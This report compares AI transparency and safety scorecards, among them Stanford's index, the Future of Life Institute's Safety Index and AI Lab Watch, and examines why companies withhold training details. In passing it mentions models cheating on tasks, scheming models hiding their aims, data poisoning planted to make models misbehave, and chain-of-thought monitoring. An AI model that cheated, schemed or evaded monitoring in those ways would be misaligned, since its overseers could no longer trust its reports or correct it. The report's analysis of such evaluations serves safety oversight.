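A company can get a very high score without answering most of these questions. A company that could truthfully give the sample answers would in principle score 100. Readers would learn that human preferences guided one stage of training, and what the company told the people who created or compared responses. They would still not know whether a grader saw the model's reasoning, how often the model cheated, what the developer did with text about AI, or whether it trained the model on anything like its safety tests.

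IBM comes closest to this in practice. Its 95 points include those for stages and objectives, even though its account of reinforcement learning has the gaps described earlier.

Companies with much lower scores have sometimes been more informative. Anthropic earned only three upstream points for Claude 4, yet it published much of the most useful evidence on cheating and safety tests. OpenAI earned no points for disclosing o3's size, computing power or training stages, but in August 2025 it reported that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish some facts about this model that it had withheld about its flagship o3, including the chip-hours, which nobody could have worked out from the weights alone.

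However, a low upstream score, like those of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, is no reason to expect a company to give fuller answers about how it shaped its models' behaviour.

### What the index set out to measure

Wan and colleagues present the index as a measure of companies' transparency and do not claim that it measures alignment. They want it to support better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition, and they hope policymakers, journalists, customers, consumers and investors will use it. A copyright lawyer, for example, would learn far more from the names of a company's data suppliers than from a paragraph about rewarding a model's reasoning. The index has only 100 points, so each new indicator on alignment would displace something that matters to another reader.

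Timing also explains some of the gaps. The team had drafted the indicators by the end of March 2025. Korbak and colleagues published their paper on monitoring written reasoning that July, and Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 card in November, after the scores were final.

This defence is weaker for indicators that already come close to these questions, because the team could have changed what they require without adding new ones. The intermediate tokens indicator could also require a company to disclose whether any reward depended on the reasoning. The overlap indicator could cover safety tests as well as capability tests, and could count invented scenarios that closely resemble the tests as overlap.

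Fixed wording would also make companies' statements easier to compare. Anthropic reports "no rewards or penalties" based on the content of Opus 4.5's reasoning. OpenAI reports no "direct optimization pressure" on gpt-oss's reasoning, and says of its models in general that it aims to avoid grading reasoning. These statements may all describe the same practice, but they differ in how far they rule out supervised training, indirect pressure and mistakes. The index already has detailed rules for how companies should report chip counts and carbon emissions, and it could add similar rules for rewards.

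## Do other scorecards look more closely at training?

Other scorecards examine a few parts of training more closely than the index does, but none covers training as broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, including what they publish about how their models should behave. Until its maker stopped updating it in September 2025, AI Lab Watch rated companies' preparations for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. The European Open Source AI Index records which training data and code developers release.

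A fourth project, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists some of the practices it tracks, such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. None of those practices involves disclosing how a company trained its model. But one of the report's warnings does apply to training. Partnership on AI argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately, which doesn't help the public.

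### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gather evidence on each company from public documents and a survey, and sort it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts award letter grades from A+ to F. Each expert grades only the domains they know well and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

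The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, in December 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C and the others got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Later editions covered seven companies in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. Anthropic has come first every time but has never scored above C+.

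In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic kept its C+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Google DeepMind kept its C. Meta rose from D to D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Mistral got an F in its first appearance.

Information sharing, the domain most like the index, has ten indicators. The two technical ones are whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it publishes a specification of how its models should behave. The other eight include signing the EU's code of practice, reporting incidents to governments, lobbying on AI laws and answering the institute's own survey. A company could do well on all ten without disclosing its data, computing power or training stages.

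Publishing technical details doesn't reliably raise the grade either. xAI publishes system prompts for several of its products but got the same D for information sharing as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which publish neither prompts nor specifications. OpenAI publishes a long specification and Google DeepMind has no detailed one, yet both got a B-.

The institute's criteria for behaviour specifications cover more than the index's. They include how a model should handle conflicts and unusual cases, how the company puts the stated values into practice, and how well that has worked. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a detailed specification. According to the evidence sheet for the reviewers, Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages of training and to create synthetic data. The sheet also records that the people who compare answers for OpenAI follow the Model Spec, and that OpenAI taught its o-series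 models, including o3, to reason about the Spec before they answer. This is more information about where the reward signal came from than either company's index report gives.

Some of this evidence became public without the company's help. In 2025 a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and had been used in supervised learning. The institute lists this under behaviour specification transparency, so a reviewer could give Anthropic credit for something it hadn't chosen to publish. Anthropic later published a new constitution, in January 2026.

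Meta has promised a specification that will cover honesty, power-seeking and whether its models accept being shut down. Meta had not published it by 3 June 2026, the institute's cut-off date.

### What companies answered in the survey

The survey could reveal more about training than any other part of the Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute can ask about facts that no company has published. The July 2025 edition printed answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part in the next edition. In 2026, five of the nine companies answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai), but xAI did not.

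Of the 35 questions in 2026, 16 were about whistleblowing and only a few concerned training. One asked whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had. Google DeepMind reported making "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, which its model card summary did not mention. This disclosure is useful because even a little extra training could in principle change how a model behaves on those tests, and the index has no indicator for changes made after testing.

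The Future of Life Institute prints the same answer, word for word, in OpenAI's column. The answer is about Gemini, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and OpenAI's real answer is missing. Google DeepMind's answer is also inconsistent. The company chose the option for companies that had described all further changes in their documentation, but then explained that the summary had left them out and that its fuller safety reports give more detail.

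Another question concerned training a model to be good at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents, to find out how much harm it could do. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5 and had instead tested versions trained only to be helpful, which it considers suitable for a model whose weights it doesn't release. It had run the more demanding test on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. These answers concern safety testing, so they don't reveal how OpenAI trained the version customers use.

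### Preparing for a model that schemes

Zach Stein-Perlman worked alone on AI Lab Watch (2025), which tracked what companies were doing to avert extreme risks. He scored seven companies from 0% to 100% in seven categories and gave each category a fixed weight. Scheming risk prevention had the second-highest weight. The table shows the July 2025 scores for the top three companies.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
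|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

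Meta scored 5% in total, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

No company scored above 8% for scheming, so the category made little difference to the gaps between their totals despite its weight. It contributed about 0.6 of Anthropic's 27 points, while safety research contributed 9.5. Google DeepMind scored highest on scheming but came second overall.

The category is also less about training than its name suggests. Stein-Perlman writes that a company that can't reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some of the models that scheme and to deploy possible schemers safely. He was especially concerned about models that companies use internally. A company could make these preparations without disclosing what it rewarded during training.

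AI Lab Watch and the index conflict in one respect. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to share information about incidents, risks and capabilities, but to hold back some research that would make AI more capable, which might include a detailed recipe for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published such a recipe for R1 and earned the index's points for training stages and objectives, but AI Lab Watch scored it 0% on sharing information about risks.

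Stein-Perlman later posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025, though he might return to it or hand it over. AI Lab Watch therefore doesn't cover any models released in 2026. Before he stopped, he had raised the scheming scores of Anthropic and OpenAI by one percentage point each. The Future of Life Institute uses his list of safety research in its Safety Index and has extended the list to May 2026.

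### Scores for released data and code

The European Open Source AI Index comes from a small team of academics and community members at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They score individual models instead of companies, and look at what a developer has released as well as what it has written. The components listed on the European Open Source AI Index include five that outsiders could use to study or rebuild a model:

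- base model data, used in pretraining
- end-user model data, used in fine-tuning
- base model weights
- end-user model weights
- training code

Further components cover documentation (including papers, model cards and datasheets), access and licences.

Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the team scores pretraining and fine-tuning data separately because the two serve different purposes. Developers often publish their fine-tuning data but keep their pretraining data private. Stanford's index doesn't separate the two in its figure for data size.

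Fine-tuning data may be the most useful release for learning what behaviour a developer encouraged. Outsiders can read the answers the model learned to imitate and check how often those answers admit uncertainty or refuse a request. This is much better evidence than a developer's statement that it wants the model to be honest. The data is less helpful for understanding reinforcement learning, because outsiders would also need the grader or its instructions, which a release of training code may not include.

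The models at the top of the list in August 2026 came mostly from universities, nonprofits and public projects. They included YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. None of the 13 companies in Stanford's 2025 edition made any of the top six models.

The European Open Source AI Index team has been blunt about better-known developers. In December 2025, it judged that the Mistral 3 models failed "to set a new standard for openness", according to its *News overview*. In an article about another company's assistant, the team called DeepSeek "at best" an open-weight model and said very little was known about the model's source code.

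A second openness scorecard, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also separates the two stages of training. It scores data disclosure from 0 to 3 for pretraining and again for post-training, then averages the two. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* counts a disclosure about an earlier model toward an update only if the developer states that the component hasn't changed. Stanford's scorers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's older descriptions of training still applied to Claude 4. With a written rule like this, a company at least knows how to resolve that uncertainty.

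### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The table compares five companies that appear in all three company scorecards. The European index isn't in the table because it rates models.

| Company | Stanford index, 2025 | Points for training stages and objectives (of 2) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Information sharing grade | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | C+ (2.66) | B+ | 27% |
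| Google | 41 | probably 2 | C (2.01) | B- | 21% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | C (2.28) | B- | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | F (0.47) | D- | 1% |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 5% |

Anthropic leads all three, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places in each. Mistral, which is not in the table, scored only 18 on Stanford's index and came last on the Safety Index. The European team was unimpressed by the openness of Mistral's models even though the company released their weights.

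This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute uses research from AI Lab Watch, so those two scorecards partly measure the same things. The three companies with the highest scores on Stanford's index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) don't appear in either safety scorecard. The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. Nobody knows whether IBM, which scored 95 for disclosure, would also get a good grade for safety practice.

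DeepSeek shows the sharpest reversal. It beats Anthropic and OpenAI on training stages and objectives in the Transparency Index but gets an F on the Safety Index, far behind both. DeepSeek earned credit on the Transparency Index for facts in its research papers. The Safety Index's reviewers looked for a safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, and found little or nothing. The European team judged DeepSeek on released materials and found it lacking because it had described its training without publishing the code.

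All three judgements can be right. An outsider can find out more about how R1 learned to reason than about how o3 did, but still has little assurance that DeepSeek looked for dangerous behaviour before releasing R1. The institute mentions one unusual disclosure by DeepSeek, which released copies of its model from partway through training that researchers could use to see when a behaviour first appeared. The institute counts this as support for outside safety research, which is part of the existential safety domain, where DeepSeek got an F.

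Meta and DeepSeek also change places, with DeepSeek one point ahead on Stanford's index and Meta well ahead on the Safety Index. Both had a D on the latter in December 2025. Meta has since published a more detailed safety framework and run more safety tests, and the institute's reviewers gave it credit for both. Neither improvement reveals more about how Meta trained Llama 4.

OpenAI scores higher than Google on the Safety Index but lower on Stanford's index and AI Lab Watch. The Safety Index's reviewers praised OpenAI for testing a broad range of risks and working with outside testers. Google beats OpenAI on Stanford's index because it discloses more facts across the whole index. On AI Lab Watch, Google scored higher mainly in the categories for safety research, scheming and planning.

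xAI has an odd result on AI Lab Watch. It scored 28% for sharing information about risks, more than twice Google DeepMind's 13%, although Google has almost three times xAI's score on Stanford's index. What AI Lab Watch measured here was how a company reports incidents, risks and capabilities, and xAI could do reasonably well on that while publishing very little about how it built its models.

The scorecards also cover different models. Stanford scored Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, while the institute's 2026 evidence covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change in models probably doesn't explain much of the difference for the three leaders, because OpenAI was already ahead of Google on the Safety Index in December 2025, the month Stanford published its scores.

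### Grades that rest on judgement

The main objection to scorecards like these is that the results depend on a few people's opinions. The Safety Index has seven reviewers, and a given domain may have fewer. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the reviewers agreed, though they can for Stanford's scorers.

OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+ on the institute's scale, so a single reviewer could have changed its grade. If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one of them had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, which is worth one point, the domain average would have risen by 1/7. The overall score would have risen by a sixth of that, or about 0.024, which is enough for a C+. The institute itself reports the grade inconsistently, with a C in its results table and a C+ in the text beside it. Axios' *AI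 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

Reviewers can also disagree with the premise of a safety measure. One called chain-of-thought monitoring "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method", while Korbak and colleagues consider it a fragile but valuable chance to catch misbehaviour. A company that took care to keep its model's reasoning readable might impress one reviewer and get no credit from another, and readers couldn't tell from the published grade which had happened.

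The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it gives them written standards for each grade. It also publishes the evidence they used. It concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers set their own weights makes grades less consistent.

This judgement would be hard to replace entirely, because some of the questions, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling a very capable model, have no yes-or-no answer. But checking whether a company publishes its system prompts takes no judgement, so the institute could give a fixed number of points for it.

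Fixed weights make a score easier to trace. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own domain on safety frameworks but left the grading to its panel. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Stein-Perlman, who used them on AI Lab Watch, described both the weights and many of the scores there as "largely judgment calls".

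When Stein-Perlman announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader objected that it was silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or 100% would mean. He had already admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but he thought the numbers conveyed a lot and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of text. That is a good reason to use the scores as a guide to the evidence, but it doesn't make a gap of a few points between two companies meaningful.

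### Credit for a particular training choice

None of these scorecards has a category or indicator that gives a fixed amount of credit for a specific alignment-relevant training choice, such as keeping graders away from a model's reasoning. The European index gives credit for releasing fine-tuning data, whatever behaviour a model learns from the data.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest, with a survey question about three principles for model reasoning. Companies could endorse any of them:

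1. Models should reason in ways that people can understand.
2. Developers should be careful about training that might teach a model to obscure its reasoning.
3. Companies should disclose the training pressures they apply to reasoning.

The third principle would give outsiders the information that Stanford's index leaves out. OpenAI endorsed only the second principle, and Z.ai endorsed the first two. The institute published no answer from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, so it lists no company as supporting disclosure.

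Even a full set of endorsements would show only what companies think developers should do. OpenAI's comments were more informative than the option it chose because they pointed to its report on accidentally grading some models' reasoning, which is the kind of fact the third principle would require. Anthropic had already said that it gave Claude Opus 4.5 no rewards or penalties for the content of its reasoning, but the institute's summary of Anthropic's safety strategy doesn't mention this.

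The institute does record Anthropic's promise to keep central logs of its important AI development work. Anthropic plans to have AI systems search these logs for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with its constitution. If the plan works, it could catch mistakes like the ones that exposed Claude's reasoning to graders. The reviewers grading existential safety saw this promise and OpenAI's account of its accident, and gave both companies a D+.

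## Why do companies withhold training details, and do their reasons hold?

Companies that explain why they withhold training details mostly say that the details would help competitors or attackers. Wan and colleagues note that in 2025 companies acknowledged or justified withholding information on some indicators they had previously left blank. An explanation alone usually earns no point, but outsiders can check it.

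Anthropic gave much the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". At least 22 of the 27 are upstream, ranging from training code to water use. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them. Amazon acknowledged doing so on 33. OpenAI wrote only "Not disclosed" for 24 of the 29 indicators on data and compute, according to Stanford CRFM's report on o3.

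The table compares the reasons in Stanford CRFM's reports on Anthropic and Google.

| Information withheld | Anthropic's reason | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Proprietary | Data poisoning and privacy attacks |
| Licensed data sources | Proprietary, and naming them would not necessarily make development more responsible | None given |
| Data size | Proprietary | None given |
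| Computing power used | Proprietary | Trade secrets and reverse engineering |
| Energy and carbon | Proprietary | No standard way to measure them |
| Organisation chart | Roles keep changing, and publishing it could put staff at risk | None given |
| Cost | Proprietary | Would expose investments and product plans |

### The risk of helping attackers

Google says that detailed information about its training data would make data poisoning easier. In data poisoning, someone plants text where a developer will collect it, to change how the model behaves. An attacker who knew which sites a developer relied on could concentrate on those. The threat matters for alignment because planted text could teach a model to misbehave in particular circumstances.

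But this reason applies to only some of what Google withholds. Google already says that it trains on public web pages, so attackers know they can try to reach its models by publishing pages of their own. Knowing the total number of training tokens wouldn't help them decide where to publish. Poisoning is also an unlikely reason to hide the names of licensed sources, since an attacker would first have to get into a publisher's archive.

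IBM named its five largest public sources, including the FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline datasets, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable. Wan and colleagues add that Anthropic and Google disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, though both cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators. A company can therefore describe a sensitive subject in general terms without publishing the details an attacker would need.

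### How much competitors could learn

Google has a better argument for withholding its computing figures. It says the number of operations used in training, combined with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its approach. Each fact might be harmless alone, so anyone judging the indicators one at a time could underestimate the risk.

Anthropic's refusal to disclose even its water use makes some sense for the same reason. In the index's sample answers, a company calculates its energy use from its computing power and its water use from its energy use, so a competitor could work backwards from water use to computing power. Dividing the sample's 20 million litres by 1.8 million litres per 1,000 megawatt-hours gives about 11,000 megawatt-hours. At 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 5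 × 10²⁵ in the sample answer for computing power.

Competitors may not gain much from learning how much computing power a company used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates for well-known models, and the index requires companies to report the amount to only one significant figure. Google also warns that such numbers could create security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering, but doesn't explain how.

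Google's reason for withholding energy and carbon figures is the weakest. Google says that precise, consistent measurement is not yet feasible and that no standard method exists. But companies can meet the indicators with a rough estimate and a description of the method, and IBM and Writer both supplied energy figures. Google also trains on its own chips, so it can't say that a cloud provider holds the information.

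Trade secrets also lose value with time. Mozilla estimated in 2026 that open-weight models take about 4.4 months to match closed models on the length of tasks they can handle. The index team published its 2025 scores at least six months after the companies chose their flagship models, and companies could disclose more after a similar delay. Google might reply that a short lead is even more worth protecting, and that companies reuse their methods in later models. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but it hardly applies to the amount of water a finished training run used.

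### What IBM and Writer prove

IBM earned every upstream point and Writer earned every compute point, so companies can disclose this information. Stanford CRFM's report on IBM names four suppliers of licensed data (OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale) and an outside auditor, Schellman, that has access to the training data. IBM also reported that developing the Granite 3.0 family took 7.7 million chip-hours, about nine times as many as the final run of its 8-billion-parameter model. Writer said its model cost $7–8 million, mostly for computing.

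Stanford HAI concludes from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises transparency and less on industry-wide incentives. On this reading, Anthropic and Google could disclose as much as IBM did but choose not to.

The other reading is that IBM and Writer had less to lose by disclosing. Neither competes at the technical frontier, and their models cost about $10 million or less, compared with $200 million in the index's sample answer. A competitor trying to build the world's best model would learn little from how IBM trained a small one. Wan and colleagues link the loss of some disclosures to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, which fits this reading.

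DeepSeek is a better test, because it competes more closely with the leading companies and still published its chip-hours and a detailed account of R1's training. But a hedge fund, High-Flyer, owns and funds DeepSeek, which may therefore depend less on selling access to its models. OpenAI published computing figures for gpt-oss but not for o3, as one would expect if disclosure does more competitive harm when it concerns a company's most valuable model.

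IBM and Writer therefore show that companies can measure and publish these facts, but not that a frontier company could do so without losing much. Stanford HAI's conclusion is too strong, because the companies that put the most effort into transparency may also be the ones with the least to lose from it.

### Copyright lawsuits

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also withhold details of their training data because they fear lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over training data, and a published list of sources could show that a developer had used their work. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't mention lawsuits in their answers about data, but a company would be unlikely to volunteer that motive.

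IBM's answers fit this explanation. IBM says it removes code without a permissive licence, along with data from a list of web addresses known to share pirated or harmful content. If those filters work, IBM risks less by naming its sources.

Only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data. Fear of lawsuits is a less convincing reason for withholding licensed sources, since the developer has paid to use them. Commercial secrecy is a more likely motive, because a competitor could approach the same suppliers, and a published price could affect the next negotiation.

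### What business customers want

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap is widest in the upstream domain, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others.

Wan and colleagues think business customers give developers a reason to disclose more. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want assurances about the training data, the results of risk tests and the available safeguards. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use can do less with that information.

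IBM appeals to this concern in its marketing by warning that some models are trained on pirated data. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says transparency was a guiding principle from the start and points to the growing use of generative AI in sensitive business systems. This is IBM's own account, published after it ranked first in the index.

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, but this doesn't account for the gap, because the other three companies that did so (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36. Some of the business-focused companies' advantage may come from how they operate. IBM, for instance, has no customer prompts in its training data to describe.

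Four companies are too few to establish a rule, though. Amazon scored only 39, two points below Google. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Demand from businesses may also do little to increase disclosure about alignment. A bank worried about lawsuits has an obvious reason to ask where a model's data came from, but it may not think to ask whether a grader saw the model's reasoning.

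### Why the largest developers score in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit that works on the safety of the most advanced AI. Five of its six members were scored in the 2025 edition, from 31 (Meta) to 46 (Anthropic). Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

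A simpler explanation is that the members are large companies with similar strengths. They have the resources to write detailed policies on how people may use their models, which earn downstream points, but they guard information about how they build them. The five scored considerably lower than the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly higher on downstream ones.

The earlier scores of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also count against the idea that these companies are trying to avoid a low rank. In 2024, they had the four lowest scores among the nine companies that appear in both editions, and all four scored even lower in 2025. They ended up in the middle of the 2025 ranking because Mistral's and Meta's scores fell further and several low-scoring companies joined the list.

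Meta doesn't fit well with Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google either. Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 100 indicators each pair of companies got the same result on. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of these four on fewer than 70, but it matched xAI and Alibaba on 75. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the closest pair, are less alike than they seem, because neither earned a point on 52 of the 85 indicators where they matched.

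The cluster could also be a coincidence. The five members fall within six consecutive places, with DeepSeek, which isn't a member, between OpenAI and Meta. If five companies were placed at random in a ranking of 13, they would fall this close together about 3% of the time (41 of 1,287 possible arrangements). That is fairly unusual, but Wan and colleagues also grouped the companies by location, business model and several other traits. With that many comparisons, one could easily produce a pattern like this by chance. Microsoft, the sixth member, might have broken the pattern if it had taken part.

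### Whether the reasons cover alignment

Anthropic and Google defend secrecy at length, but neither claimed that its training stages or objectives were trade secrets. Anthropic said it has too many objectives to list. Google earned the points for both stages and objectives, according to Stanford CRFM's report on Gemini 2.5. Google listed data filtering, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It said the last two align the model with its policies, and that some of the feedback comes from a "critic" instead of a person.

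Google also described how it makes synthetic data for safety training. It uses existing models to write prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, then revises the model's bad responses using methods "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" and help from people. Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, called the purpose of its own synthetic data proprietary. The two companies evidently disagree about whether this kind of general description reveals a secret.

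Google mentions "custom data generation recipes" in the same answer but doesn't publish them. A developer can describe what it rewarded without revealing the prompts, grading instructions, tasks and settings that someone would need to repeat the training. For example, a statement that no reward depended on the content of a model's reasoning wouldn't be enough for a competitor to build a model, and it wouldn't help an attacker decide where to plant text or an author prove copying.

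A full post-training recipe is different because developers rely on post-training for capabilities as well as conduct, so a competitor could use the recipe to build a stronger model. It might also be among the research that Stein-Perlman wanted companies to hold back. Publishing grading instructions or safety tests in full could also spoil them, since later models might train on the text and learn what the graders look for.

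Companies can publish useful facts without going to either extreme. Anthropic reported how often Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on several kinds of task without releasing the tasks. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning. Both companies compete at the frontier, so critics can't dismiss these disclosures by saying the company had little to lose, as they might with IBM's. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to report how readable their models' reasoning is, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey OpenAI did not endorse a general duty to disclose the training pressures applied to that reasoning.

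Even a short statement can cause problems for a company, mainly because it may be embarrassing or wrong. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because risk results could expose them to lawsuits. Admitting that a model learned to cheat could also expose a company to lawsuits, and to criticism that a competitor avoids by saying nothing. A company also has to check its records before it can say what its graders saw, as Anthropic's unnoticed error with Opus 4.6 showed. That takes time, but a developer that wants to rely on its model's reasoning needs to do it even if it publishes nothing.

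## Did being ranked change what companies disclose?

The index has led companies to publish new facts about their models, mostly in the reports they write for it. It has also led a few companies to improve their own documentation, but no one has reported a case where it changed how a company trained a model. European Union law now also influences what companies disclose. In August 2026 the EU gained the power to fine companies that don't publish a summary of their training data, and several companies that had not written a report for the 2025 index have now published a summary.

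### New information in 2024

The best evidence that the index had an effect comes from 2024, when the team first asked companies to write their own reports. All 14 companies disclosed something new. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 new pieces of information, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. These raised the average score by 14.2 points, to 58. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half their points from these new disclosures.

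Some of the new facts concerned training. Six companies disclosed how much computing power they had used, four disclosed how long training took, and four disclosed how much energy it used. Three described their hardware, three named its owner, and two reported carbon emissions. The company Writer, for example, reported using 8.2 × 10²³ operations and 812 megawatt-hours of energy.

AI21 Labs improved most on training methods, going from none of the four available points in 2023 to all four in 2024, including those for training stages and objectives. Its flagship was Jurassic-2 in both years, so it gained the points by better describing the same training. Amazon gained two methods points, but for a different model from the year before. Of the other six companies scored in both years, five kept the same methods score and Stability AI lost a point.

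The largest group of new facts concerned data workers, and much of it was companies saying they used no outside workers. Aleph Alpha disclosed that it employed all of its data workers directly, in Germany and under German labour law. These facts matter to anyone concerned about working conditions, but readers can't tell from them which answers the workers encouraged a model to give.

Companies responded very differently to the same request. OpenAI disclosed only one new fact, and its score rose by one point. It explained that it had no way to detect text from GPT-4 because it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text, which wasn't accurate enough. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in the same half-year, also without changing its model.

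The index is very likely why companies disclosed the facts that first appeared in these reports. AI21 Labs might eventually have published its carbon emissions anyway, but it did so in a document it produced only because the index team asked for it.

### Changes after companies saw their scores

After companies saw their provisional scores for the 2025 edition, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, or about one point for every two indicators they revised.

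This is a cleaner test than comparing one edition with the next, because each company's flagship model and the indicators stayed the same. The exchanges took place mainly in August and September, so companies also had little time to change for other reasons.

However, not all of the 9.71 points came from new disclosures. Companies also pointed out facts the team had missed and explained answers the scorers had found unclear. A few scores changed because the team corrected its own inconsistencies. The gain is therefore an upper limit on how much new information companies published at this stage, and it isn't clear how much of that information concerned training.

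Some companies probably disclosed for the first time in 2025 how they protect their model weights from theft. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the US government that included securing their weights. Research cited by Wan and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were meeting this commitment. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. The two sets of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

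### Why fewer companies took part

The drop in participation is the clearest evidence against a lasting effect. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote a report (74%). In 2025, only 7 of 23 did (30%), and all seven had taken part before.

The fall looks worse than it was, because the team invited a different set of companies. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies invited, and 11 of those 22 had written reports in 2024. Seven of these 11 (64%) did so again, while Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not. None of the other 11 named companies, which include Apple, Nvidia and DeepSeek, agreed to write a report.

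01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined the team's invitation, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply. Wan and colleagues report three reasons for declining: not being an AI developer, lack of time and a focus on business customers. None of these was that a particular disclosure would do harm. The last reason is odd, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

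A poor score may also discourage a company from taking part again. Cohere and Inflection appeared in the 2023 edition but declined to write reports for the next one. Inflection had been among the three lowest scorers. The other two stayed and improved, AI21 Labs by 50 points and Amazon by 29. A low rank could drive one company to improve and another to leave, but three cases are too few to tell how often either happens.

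AI21 Labs, which had gained the most in 2024, and other companies also withdrew some of what they had disclosed. Any pressure from the ranking wasn't enough to make them publish the same facts about their next model.

### Other explanations for the gains

Testing whether being ranked changed what companies disclose would require a comparison group of similar, unranked companies, which the index doesn't have. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to establish why a company changes its behaviour, and they conclude only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvements.

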